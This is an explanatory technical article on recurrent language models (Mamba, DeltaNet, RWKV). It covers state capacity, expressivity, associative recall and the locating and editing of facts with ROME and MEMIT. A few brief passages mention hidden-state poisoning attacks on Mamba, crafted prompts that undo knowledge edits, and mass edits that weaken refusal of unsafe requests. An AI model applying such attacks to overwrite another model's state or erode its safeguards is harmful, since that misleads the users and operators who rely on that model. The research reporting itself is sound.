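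Yang and colleagues note that this update is the same as one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on the squared error between the stored value and the new one. Schlag and colleagues proposed DeltaNet in 2021, but their training method had to process text one token at a time. Yang and colleagues found a way to process stretches of text in parallel, and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights that predicted text better than Mamba. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer used in Qwen3.8, combines DeltaNet's correction with Mamba-2's decay.

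RWKV arrived at a similar design over several versions. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists their update rules side by side. RWKV-5 has a matrix state with fixed decay rates. In RWKV-6, the rates depend on the token, and each column of the matrix has its own rate. RWKV-7 adds a version of DeltaNet's correction that can use different keys for removing old content and writing new content. It can also remove a different share of the old content for each component of the key.

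Peng and colleagues limited RWKV-7's retention factors to no less than about 0.55 to keep training stable. RWKV-7 would therefore need at least eight tokens to clear 99% of its state through decay alone, while Mamba can do it in one. RWKV-7 also uses "token shift" instead of a short convolution, blending each token's vector with the previous token's.

Mamba-3 keeps Mamba-2's single retention factor but changes the update in three ways. It writes a blend of the current and previous tokens' contributions, in proportions that depend on the current token. It also groups the state's numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the current token. In one variant, each head writes several inputs at once into a state of the same size.

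The blended write, together with some added constants, makes the separate short convolution unnecessary. In a test of a model with 440 million weights, Lahoti and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it. Mamba-3 still has to store one token's contribution briefly outside the main state.

### The size of the state

Mamba-2.8b has 64 layers, twice as many as Pythia-2.8b, because Gu and Dao replace each transformer layer, which has an attention part and a feedforward part, with two Mamba blocks. The model has a width of 2,560, and by Gu and Dao's count the main projections of each block have 6 × 2,560² weights. That comes to 2.5 billion weights over 64 blocks, and the vocabulary and smaller parts make up the rest of the 2.8 billion.

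The recurrent state has 5,120 channels per layer and 16 numbers per channel, for a total of about 5.2 million numbers across all layers. The table compares this with Pythia's cache, which stores 163,840 numbers per token.

| Carried state | Calculation | Numbers | Equivalent in Pythia-2.8b's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b, recurrent state | 64 × 5,120 × 16 | 5,242,880 | 32 tokens |
| Mamba-2.8b, short convolution | 64 × 5,120 × 3 | 983,040 | 6 tokens |
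| Mamba-2 2.7B, recurrent state | 64 × 5,120 × 128 | 41,943,040 | 256 tokens |

Mamba-2's state is eight times as large as Mamba's because each channel holds 128 numbers instead of 16. Each RWKV-7 head stores a 64 × 64 matrix, so an RWKV-7 model with Pythia-2.8b's width and number of layers would have a state of 5.2 million numbers, the same size as Mamba-2.8b's.

These comparisons measure storage, not how much a model remembers. Mamba-2.8b's state is the size of 32 cache entries, but it can hold traces of the whole text rather than only the last 32 tokens, and the cache itself contains a lot of repetition. The number of equivalent tokens also depends on the transformer. Llama-3.1-8B shares keys and values among its query heads and stores only 65,536 numbers per token, so the same Mamba-2 state holds as many numbers as its cache does for 640 tokens.

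A model's performance also depends on how well it uses its state. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 had about the same perplexity as Mamba-2 even though its state was half the size.

### State-space duality

A Mamba-2 layer gives the same outputs whether a computer runs it as a recurrence or as a form of attention. Dao and Gu call this state-space duality. Leaving out the *D* term and writing out the sum over past tokens gives:

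*y*ₜ = Σⱼ (*a*ₜ *a*ₜ₋₁ ⋯ *a*ⱼ₊₁) (*C*ₜ · *B*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ

In this formula, *C*ₜ acts as a query, *B*ⱼ as a key and *x*ⱼ as a value. The product of retention factors reduces the weight of older tokens. No retention factors apply to the current token, so its weight is *C*ₜ · *B*ₜ.

The derivation depends on each *a*ₜ being a single number, which lets it move to the front of the product. In the original Mamba, each of the 16 numbers in a channel decays at its own rate, so the factors stay inside the product and the result matches attention less closely.

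The practical benefit is faster training. The attention form consists of large matrix multiplications, which run efficiently on modern chips, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. The recurrence requires less computation for long texts but uses the chips less efficiently. Dao and Gu's training algorithm uses the attention form within short stretches of text and the recurrence between them. It runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's, which made the larger states practical.

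Despite the duality, Mamba-2 is not equivalent to an ordinary transformer. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With the oldest token first and a retention of 0.9, Mamba-2 would turn the same scores into weights of 2.43, 0.90 and 0. Its weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, and a very good match doesn't reduce the weights of other tokens.

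*State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, explains that writing softmax attention in this form would require keys and queries of infinite length, and therefore an infinitely large state. Dao and Gu add in a footnote that, despite the paper's title, the connections "only relate to certain flavors of attention".

The duality does not turn a recurrent state into a cache, because the attention form needs *B*ⱼ and *x*ⱼ for every past token and the state keeps only their decayed sum. To compute how strongly each token's write contributes to each output, in a form much like an attention map, an investigator needs the text to rerun the model on and not just a saved state.

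### What the state can keep track of

Some tasks require more than storing information. Suppose a text describes people repeatedly pressing a light switch, and a model has to say whether the light is on. The obvious method is to keep one number and flip its sign at every press. A Mamba layer can't do this, because its retention factors are always positive. It can count the presses by adding 1 each time, but a higher layer then has to work out whether the count is odd, which gets harder as the count grows.

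Mamba-3 can flip the sign by rotating a pair of numbers by 180 degrees. Lahoti and colleagues trained small models on short sequences of this kind and tested them on longer ones, scaling the scores so that guessing gives about zero. Mamba-3 scored 100, but only 2.3 without the rotation, and Mamba-2 scored 0.9. The results were similar for modular arithmetic with brackets, where Mamba-3 scored 87.8 and Mamba-2 scored 0.9. Mamba-2 did better without brackets, scoring 47.8 to Mamba-3's 98.5.

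Keeping track of objects that change places is harder still. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) give the example of five people who each have a coin and trade coins in pairs. To say who ends up with a particular coin, a model has to combine all the trades in order. They prove that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹. If so, the coin problem lies outside TC⁰, and no Mamba model with a fixed number of layers can solve it for texts of every length.

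Merrill and colleagues also trained models on a closely related problem with five objects and recorded how many layers each needed to get 90% of sequences right. A classic recurrent network needed one layer at every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew. Mamba and S4 often needed fewer layers than the transformer and never needed more, so they were somewhat better at approximate tracking. All three also needed extra layers for an easier problem known to be in TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain all of their difficulties.

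The word "illusion" in the title of "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" refers to computing power. Mamba carries information from token to token, but this recurrence doesn't let it solve step-by-step problems that a transformer can't.

The proof for Mamba requires both that the update is linear and that each number in the state evolves separately. Merrill and colleagues built a variant of S4 in which each token determines a full matrix that mixes the numbers in the state. Its update is still linear in the state, and it learned the five-object problem with a single layer. DeltaNet's correction also mixes numbers. If βₜ can go up to 2 instead of 1, the correction can exactly swap two numbers in each row of the state, as trading two coins requires.

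In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) state that SSMs with linear updates are no more expressive than transformers, but this claim is too broad. They also list DeltaNet with a wider eigenvalue range and RWKV-7 among the designs that are more expressive, and report that mixing Gated DeltaNet layers with attention gives a more powerful model than either alone.

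Peng and colleagues prove that RWKV-7 can recognize every regular language with a fixed number of layers. This covers any task that requires tracking which of a fixed, finite set of situations holds, including the light switch and the five coins. The released language models may lack this ability, because Peng and colleagues restricted the range of negative factors in them after training became unstable.

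An informal experiment with very small models tested whether recurrence helps with reasoning that never appears in the text. Each model wrote out the running total of a simple sum while tracking a second calculation that it could write down only at the end. A four-layer Mamba managed shorter hidden calculations than a four-layer transformer. When the experimenter changed Mamba's recurrence so that channels could exchange information, the model learned the task, and it did slightly better when the added step was purely linear. The result fits the theory that Mamba lacked mixing between channels, though one toy task can't show what large models do.

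Classic recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function at every update, as does the Sokoban-playing network discussed in a later section. What a layer in these networks keeps can therefore depend on what its state already contains. In Mamba, Δₜ depends on the layer's input and not on its state. If layer 10 has stored the request for French, that information can't affect what layer 10 keeps from the next token. It can affect what layer 11 keeps, because layer 11 receives what layer 10 reads out. When several such steps depend on one another within one token, each therefore needs a later layer than the one before, as in a transformer, unless the model writes an intermediate result into the text.

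## How each architecture recalls something said earlier

If a user mentions a door code early in a conversation and asks for it much later, the model has to pick out one item from everything it has read. Researchers study this ability with a simple task called associative recall. For example:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

Each letter is a key, and the digit after it is its value. The final C is the query, and the correct next token is 3. Keys, values and queries here are tokens in the text, not the vectors an attention layer computes. The pairs are random and change with every sequence, so the weights can't contain the answer and the model has to get it from its carried state.

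### Induction and direct retrieval

Transformers usually solve this task by induction, which takes two attention layers. The first layer copies each key into the vector of the next token, so the vector for 3 also contains C. At the query, the second layer matches the final C to the copy stored at 3 and copies the 3 to the output. In direct retrieval, a single layer brings the answer to the query token, and no earlier layer has to store the key at the value token.

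In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested which method different designs learn. They trained small two-layer models on sequences with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, then measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer. Attention reached 100%. Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, reached 98.9%. (Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a fixed-size matrix can replace the cache.) Mamba reached 90.3% and DeltaNet 85.3%, while two older designs, Hyena and H3, reached 30% and 2%.

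To locate the stored pair, Arora and colleagues removed the information needed to answer by corrupting the key, for example by changing the first C to another letter. They then restored the original vector at only one token, just before the second layer. If restoring the value token brings the answer back, the first layer must have copied the key there, as in induction. If restoring the query token brings it back, the first layer had already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the widest models, which have 256 numbers in the residual stream.

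| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Attention and Based use induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet retrieve the answer in the first layer. One narrower Mamba model retrieved it in the second layer instead. Tests of one-layer models confirmed the difference. Mamba answered 96% of questions correctly, more than it did with two layers, but attention failed.

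Transformers store the link between a key and its value at the value token. An experimenter who expects the same of Mamba would patch that token and see no effect, even though Mamba can recall the pair.

### The short convolution

A single Mamba layer still has to connect C with 3 before it can store them as a pair. Its short convolution, which blends each token with the three before it, can do this. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or shortened it to one token, Mamba failed to learn the task, but it succeeded when the convolution covered two tokens.

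They then restored the convolution's output at individual tokens. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task at least partly, the information about the key was at the next key. In the example, the next key is F. The convolution there covers F, 3, C and 2, so the layer can write C and 3 to its state together. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba also performs a kind of induction, but inside one layer. The convolution links the key to its value, and the recurrent state carries that link to the query.

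Other researchers dispute how much Mamba needs the convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto's *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (2025) reports more than 3,000 training runs, in which recurrent models learned recall only within a narrow range of learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights). Earlier comparisons could easily have missed that range. The paper also reports that Mamba performs well without the convolution, and that adding one lets a single-layer transformer solve the recall task.

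Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested one-layer models with 1,024 numbers of state, with and without the convolution. With 32 pairs, the convolution raised accuracy from 15% to 59% in Mamba-2 and from 52% to 98% in Gated DeltaNet. Better learning rates raised accuracy without the convolution to 87% in Gated DeltaNet, but only to 17% in Mamba-2. Much of the gap in Gated DeltaNet therefore came from how hard the model was to train. Mamba-2 still needed the convolution in this test, but the models had only 29,000 weights, so the test can't show whether large ones need it too.

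### Pairs that are not side by side

In ordinary language, related words are often further apart. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", the next word should be "John", but extra words could separate "John" from "chicken" in the first sentence. A convolution with fixed weights over four tokens can't handle every distance.

Arora and colleagues built a second task, Associative Treecall, to test this. A random grammar generates tree-structured sequences in which children appear at varying distances from their parent token, and the model has to name the parent of a given token. Most designs used the same method as before, and Mamba matched or beat every other design at each width.

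Mamba also learned this task without the convolution. At the largest width it scored 93.4%, higher than Based with its convolutions. This time, restoring the vector at the value token recovered the answer, so Mamba had learned two-layer induction much like a transformer's. A patching result from one Mamba model therefore may not hold for another trained on a different task.

The scores partly reflect memorization, because the grammar makes some pairings more common than others. When Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the question-answer combinations out of training, attention's accuracy was 96% on familiar combinations but only 68% on new ones.

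### How much a fixed state can hold

No model with a fixed-size state can copy arbitrarily long text. A state of *S* numbers with *b* bits each has at most 2^(*Sb*) possible settings. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ⁿ possible texts of length *n*. To reproduce any of them exactly, the model needs a different setting for each, so:

*n* ≤ *S* *b* / log₂ *V*

Mamba-2.8b's state consists of 5.2 million 16-bit numbers, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000 it can store at most roughly 5.4 million random tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable and can be compressed further, so the state could hold more of it, but still a limited amount. A transformer avoids this limit because its cache grows with the text.

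The same reasoning applies to associative recall. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of bits any fixed-state model needs grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. According to Okpekpe and Orvieto, Jelassi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the state needed for copying grows in proportion to the length of the text.

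These bounds matter for recalling long lists and copying text word for word. An instruction such as "Answer only in French" takes very few bits, so a state of several million numbers can easily hold it. In practice, recall fails long before a model reaches the theoretical limit.

### Interference between stored pairs

Koren and colleagues explain Mamba's recall as a form of hashing. A hash table turns each key into a short code and uses that code to store and find the key's value. In a simplified Mamba without decay or gates, the learned weights turn each key into a vector of *N* numbers, and the layer stores the value under that vector. Vectors that are not exactly at right angles interfere, as in Mamba-2's matrix state, so a query returns the matching value plus a small error from every other key-value pair.

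The errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of pairs. For *F* pairs, a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a model of width *D*, Koren and colleagues predict that the chance of a correct answer is about:

*p* ≈ Φ(√(*ND* / *F*) − √(2 ln *V*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. With a vocabulary of 8,192, the model should answer half the questions correctly when *ND* is 18 times the number of pairs, and 98% when it is 39 times. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the required *ND*, while quadrupling the vocabulary raises the *ND* needed for 98% accuracy by only about 10%.

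Koren and colleagues compared the formula with trained one-layer models, using vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and the best of several training runs at each size. The simplified models followed the formula closely. Full Mamba models followed the same curve after one constant was adjusted, and did somewhat better than the simplified ones. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion weights, recall also got worse as the number of facts grew, and the model with the largest state kept the most.

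Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found a similar rule for linear attention and DeltaNet. With a vocabulary of 8,192, their models could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. With a vocabulary of 32,768, plain linear attention could recall about one for every 36. If the state stayed the same size, changing the number of weights or dividing the state among more heads usually made little difference.

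Accuracy declined gradually as the number of pairs grew, which is what interference would produce. A memory with a fixed number of separate slots would instead work perfectly until it was full. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the same dependence on state size for linear attention with decay, while softmax attention kept its accuracy at 99.9% or higher throughout.

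*Direct access attention* (2026) estimates how many key-value pairs linear attention can recall by counting independent key directions, which gives 264 pairs for 22 heads with 12 key dimensions each. Lindqvist and Orvieto's results suggest that the total size of the state is a better guide, since changing the number of key dimensions had little effect when the state size was fixed.

### Capacity that training leaves unused

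Standard training doesn't teach recurrent models to use all their capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers only on recall, with the same state size as a layer in their language models. Given 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 and a plain linear attention layer recalled 3,018.

They then trained language models with about 340 million weights on ordinary web text and tested how well the models copied a passage. At every step, the model received the correct words so far and had to predict the next one. For passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer was right 95% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was right roughly 50% of the time, about the same as when it hadn't seen the passage.

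Further training on copying raised DeltaNet's accuracy to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens without changing the size of its state. The state was already large enough, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use it for copying. The extra training also lowered DeltaNet's accuracy from 49% to 22% on text it hadn't already seen.

Ordinary text may give models too little practice at recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of its tokens complete a rare word pair that appeared earlier in the same text. In the last fifth of training, they therefore repeated some sentences and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. All four recurrent designs then caught up with a transformer trained in the standard way on rare pairs from far back in the text, though they became slightly worse at general prediction. Lindqvist and Orvieto did not test Mamba itself, although Mamba-2's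 update is closely related.

### Failing to store the right item

Recall can also fail when the model has to remember only one thing. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models a name, then a phonebook, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the model could ignore every other entry, so it needed to keep only ten digits, or about 33 bits. The larger model's state has 58.7 million numbers. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook got longer. Waleffe and colleagues had earlier found that Mamba did much worse than transformers on this kind of task.

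Adding the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks. To find out why, Yarden and colleagues looked at the step size Δ, which controls how strongly a layer writes a token to its state. They copied the Δ values of the ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to that of the marked run, and the reverse swap lowered it to that of the unmarked run. Multiplying Δ at those ten tokens by a constant made recall nearly perfect. This shows that the state had room for the number and that the model could read it back, but it isn't a practical fix because the experimenter has to know which entry matters.

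With the marker, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could tell the right entry from the others after one or two layers. Without the marker, this took nearly ten layers, and the Δ values didn't reflect the difference until several layers after that. Changing Δ helped most in the early and middle layers, so some of the layers that should have stored the number ran before the information that it mattered was available to them. Mamba's design makes this more likely because a layer that has stored the requested name can't use it to set its own Δ.

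Boesch and Wee found a more complete failure in their small models. They placed four pairs at the start of a sequence, followed by irrelevant tokens and a question. Attention answered correctly every time, while Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 scored about 2%, no better than guessing. The same kind of Gated DeltaNet had recalled 32 pairs with 98% accuracy when no irrelevant tokens came before the question. The recurrent models did equally badly at 64, 128 and 256 tokens. If the pairs were slowly decaying, recall should have been better in the shorter sequences.

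Boesch and Wee think the models failed because they never learned to ignore the irrelevant tokens, which then overwrote the pairs. One answer per sequence gave them little to learn from. The models solved the task in 7 of 10 runs when training varied the length of the gap between the pairs and the question, compared with 1 of 10 when they got more questions per sequence but the gap stayed the same. At 512 tokens, lengthening the gap on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, but lengthening it only while the model kept answering accurately succeeded in all six. These results are preliminary, and the explanation rests mainly on what training could fix, not on direct examination of the state.

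*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) showed that an attacker can also deliberately overwrite a Mamba model's state with hostile text, erasing much of the information it held.

### Recency and position

Because of decay, recurrent models should remember recent text best, and some results fit this. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare tokens that appeared twice in a text after the same preceding token, so a model could predict the second occurrence from the first. When the two were up to 511 tokens apart, the recurrent models typically gave the right token 12 to 21% less probability than the transformer did. At 512 tokens or more, they gave it 41 to 57% less.

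The difference was much smaller when a different token came before the second occurrence. Recurrent models therefore have particular trouble using an exact cue to find something far back, rather than with distant text in general. A test can miss this weakness because of how its questions are worded. On a set of trivia questions with altered answers in the supporting text, the transformer gave the altered answer 16% of the time and the best recurrent model 14%. When the prompt repeated the four words that came just before the answer, they gave it 74% and 60% of the time.

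Recurrent designs differ in whether they recall early or recent text better. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy random tokens, DeltaNet and two related designs were 1.41 times as accurate on the last 16 tokens as on the first 16. Plain linear attention and one version with decay did better on the first 16. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, describe a proposal based on the idea that Mamba's recency bias comes from decay rates that end up too similar. Under this proposal, one part of the state never decays and another resets immediately.

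Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested how a token's position in the prompt affects recall in four transformers and three recurrent models. They repeated one token several times among random tokens, ended the prompt with that same token, and measured the probability each model gave to every token that had followed it earlier. All seven models gave these tokens higher probability than others, but the effect of position varied. Mistral, a transformer, gave more probability to those later in the prompt, while Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model, gave more to earlier ones. The effect of position did not differ consistently between the two architectures.

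In a harder test, Bajaj and colleagues placed five three-token sequences in a prompt, separated by 200 random tokens. All five had the same middle token, so the model had to use the first token to choose the right ending. The four transformers and RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrent layers with local attention, mostly gave the correct ending the highest probability. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially when the right sequence was near the end of the prompt, which is the opposite of what we would expect if their memory simply faded over time. The Mamba model had 130 million weights, far fewer than the others, but Falcon-Mamba has 7 billion.

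Transformers have a different weakness with texts longer than those they trained on. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a transformer and DeltaNet to copy passages of up to 4,096 tokens. The transformer's accuracy fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet's declined gradually and was still 62% at 16,384. A transformer can therefore have the whole passage in its cache and still fail to find the right entries, because its attention hasn't learned to work at those distances.

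Bajaj and colleagues also tested which parts of the recurrent models produced this kind of recall. They ranked the channels by their estimated influence on the correct continuation and switched off the top 5%. In the test with one repeated token, this reduced the recall signal by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, while switching off the same number of random channels reduced it by 6% and 11%. Recall therefore seems to depend on a fairly small set of channels. But switching off channels changed the block output, not the recurrent state, so the result doesn't show that these channels' states held the information.

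## Facts stored in the weights and how they are edited

A model that completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball" learned that fact in training, since the prompt doesn't contain it. The fact is stored in the model's weights, so it is available in every conversation. Researchers first worked out how to find and change such facts in transformers, and several of their methods also work on Mamba.

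### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. In the first run, which was normal, the model answered "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model got the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the normal run. If "Seattle" came back, the answer depended on information in that vector. They called this method causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching.

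Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring it in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is expected because the model produces its answer from there.

The feedforward part of a transformer layer, also called an MLP, processes one token's vector at a time. At the last subject token, restoring feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feedforward parts retrieve stored facts about the Space Needle once the name is complete, and that attention later copies the result to the last token.

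### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues tested this idea by changing the weights with a method called rank-one model editing (ROME). A feedforward part widens the token's vector with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result with a second matrix, *W*. ROME treats *W* as a lookup table in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is the value stored under it. The model computes both vectors afresh for each token and, unlike an attention layer's keys and values, does not cache them.

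To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It chooses the key. It runs the model on the name "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that enter *W* at the last token of the name. The average, *k*₁, is roughly what *W* receives whenever the model has just read "Space Needle".
2. It chooses the value. Gradient descent searches for an output vector, *v*₁, that makes "Paris" as likely as possible when it replaces *W*'s output at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. No weights change in this step.
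3. It changes *W* so that *k*₁ returns *v*₁:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*₁ − *W k*₁)(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁)

The first bracket is the difference between ROME's target value and the one *W* currently returns. Multiplying this column of numbers by a row gives a rank-one matrix, meaning one whose rows are all multiples of one another. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*₁ gives exactly *v*₁.

The matrix *C*, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records the directions in which keys usually point. Using *C* keeps the edit away from directions that many subjects share. Suppose keys have two numbers, the first usually large and the second small, so that *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If *k*₁ is (1, 1) and another subject's key is (1, 0), the edit shifts the other subject's value by about 1% of the correction, compared with half without *C*.

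Without *C*, and with a key of length one, the formula is identical to DeltaNet's update at full writing strength. DeltaNet applies the update to the recurrent state at every token, and the result lasts as long as that state, whereas ROME applies it once to the weights, where it lasts until someone edits them again.

On a set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards.

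### What an edit leaves behind

An edit that changes a model's answer doesn't necessarily remove the old fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows that carefully constructed prompts can make edited transformers return to the original answer, partly because later attention layers bring the original information to the last token. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) finds that ROME edits in higher layers succeed on the original wording of a question but often fail on rephrased versions.

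Where facts are stored also varies more between models than the 2022 results suggested. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models matched the earlier results, but in Qwen models the early attention layers contributed more than the feedforward parts. One test conflicted with this result, because cutting off those attention layers after restoring the subject's vector barely reduced the effect. A stronger intervention, which set the layers' outputs to zero, again pointed to attention. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) reports that editing attention and feedforward weights together works better than editing feedforward weights alone.

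Later methods can make thousands of edits. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts changes to directions that a sample of existing facts doesn't use, and its mathematical guarantee covers only those facts. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit. The new answer became more likely than the old one for 99% of the facts, but specificity, which measures whether answers about related subjects stay the same, fell from 89% to 69%. Performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made the models less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

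### The same tracing in Mamba-2.8b

Mamba has no feedforward parts, so it was unclear whether any of this would carry over. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, the transformer of similar size described earlier. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé so that the model answered "soccer". They then restored one internal vector at a time from the Jordan run and measured how far "basketball" recovered:

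effect = (*p* restored − *p* swapped) / (*p* original − *p* swapped)

If "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 in the original run, 0.1 after the swap, and 0.45 after restoring a vector, the effect is 0.5.

Averaged over 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the last subject token in early and middle layers and at the last prompt token in late layers, as in transformers. The effect shifted abruptly from the subject token to the prompt token after layer 46 of 64. This shift was sharper than in Pythia.

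Sharma and colleagues next restored individual parts of the Mamba block, ten layers at a time. The output of the recurrence, before the gate multiplies it, had a strong effect only at the last prompt token, much like attention in a transformer. The output of the whole block had strong effects at both the subject and the last token. The gate's effect was weak everywhere, though stronger at the subject than at the last token. Mamba therefore has no counterpart to the transformer's feedforward part, which matters at the subject but not at the last token.

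Sharma and colleagues tested which parts of the later blocks the effect at the subject passes through. They restored the residual stream at the subject while holding the gate, the recurrence or the block output at its values from the swapped run. In roughly the first 27 layers, holding any of the three weakened the effect considerably. Holding the block output weakened it most, but the test is biased toward that result because the block output contains the contributions of the other two. When they corrected for this by subtracting the effects of the gate and the recurrence, some effect at the subject remained. The correction is only rough, since the block multiplies the gate and the recurrence together, so their effects need not add up.

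### Editing Mamba's matrices

ROME needs only a matrix with an identifiable input and output, and each Mamba block has three large matrices of this kind. Sharma and colleagues edited each of the three, one layer at a time, using the first 2,000 examples from CounterFact. CounterFact is Meng and colleagues' dataset of false claims, such as that Emmanuel Macron is president of England.

They scored each edit on three measures. Efficacy is how often the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, generalization is how often this happens with rephrased prompts, and specificity is how often answers about similar subjects stay correct. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. For example, scores of 100, 100 and 10 give 25.

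| Matrix | What it does in the block | Result of editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Input matrix | Widens the vector for the convolution and the recurrence | Works in many layers, but early-layer edits generalize poorly |
| Gate matrix | Computes the gate | Often works, but fails suddenly in some middle layers and declines after about layer 43 |
| Output matrix | Narrows the gated result to form the block output | Best overall, declines after about layer 43 |

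Edits to any of the three matrices worked well over a range of early and middle layers. The decline after layer 43 fits the tracing results, because by then the model has nearly finished using the vector at the subject. A successful edit shows that a matrix can hold a new fact and that the rest of the model will use it, but it doesn't prove that the original fact was stored there. Sharma and colleagues point out that Hase and colleagues had already found in transformers that the places activation patching identifies are not always the best places to edit.

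*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) also edits Mamba-2.8b, using a version of MEMIT to teach it false facts about the order of the months. The further a false answer was from the true one, the more the edit distorted the model's internal representations of the months. The same happened in Llama-3-8B, so weight editing seems to have similar side effects in both architectures.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that facts are localized in this way because both models read from left to right. A model can first recognize the subject at the end of its name, and looking up facts there makes them available to everything that follows. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) complicates this explanation because its tracing found the same two places in masked diffusion models, although the effect at the subject was weaker and more spread out. These models fill in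 hidden tokens instead of always writing the next one. One of them, Dream, started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model, so it may have inherited the pattern.

### Reading a relation with a linear map

Once a model has processed "Michael Jordan", the vector at the last token of the name may contain many facts about him, such as his sport and his birthplace. Linear relation decoding tests whether a simple formula can extract one of these facts from the vector. Hernandez and colleagues developed the method for transformers in 2023, and Sharma and colleagues applied it to Mamba.

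For a relation such as "plays the sport", they replaced the model's remaining computation *F* with a linear approximation:

*F*(*s*) ≈ β *J s* + *b*

Here *s* is the subject's vector from a middle layer. The matrix *J* describes how the model's final vector changes when *s* changes slightly, and the vector *b* is a constant offset. Both are averages over five example subjects. β scales the result. Sharma and colleagues applied the same *J* and *b* to other subjects and counted how often the formula gave the correct answer.

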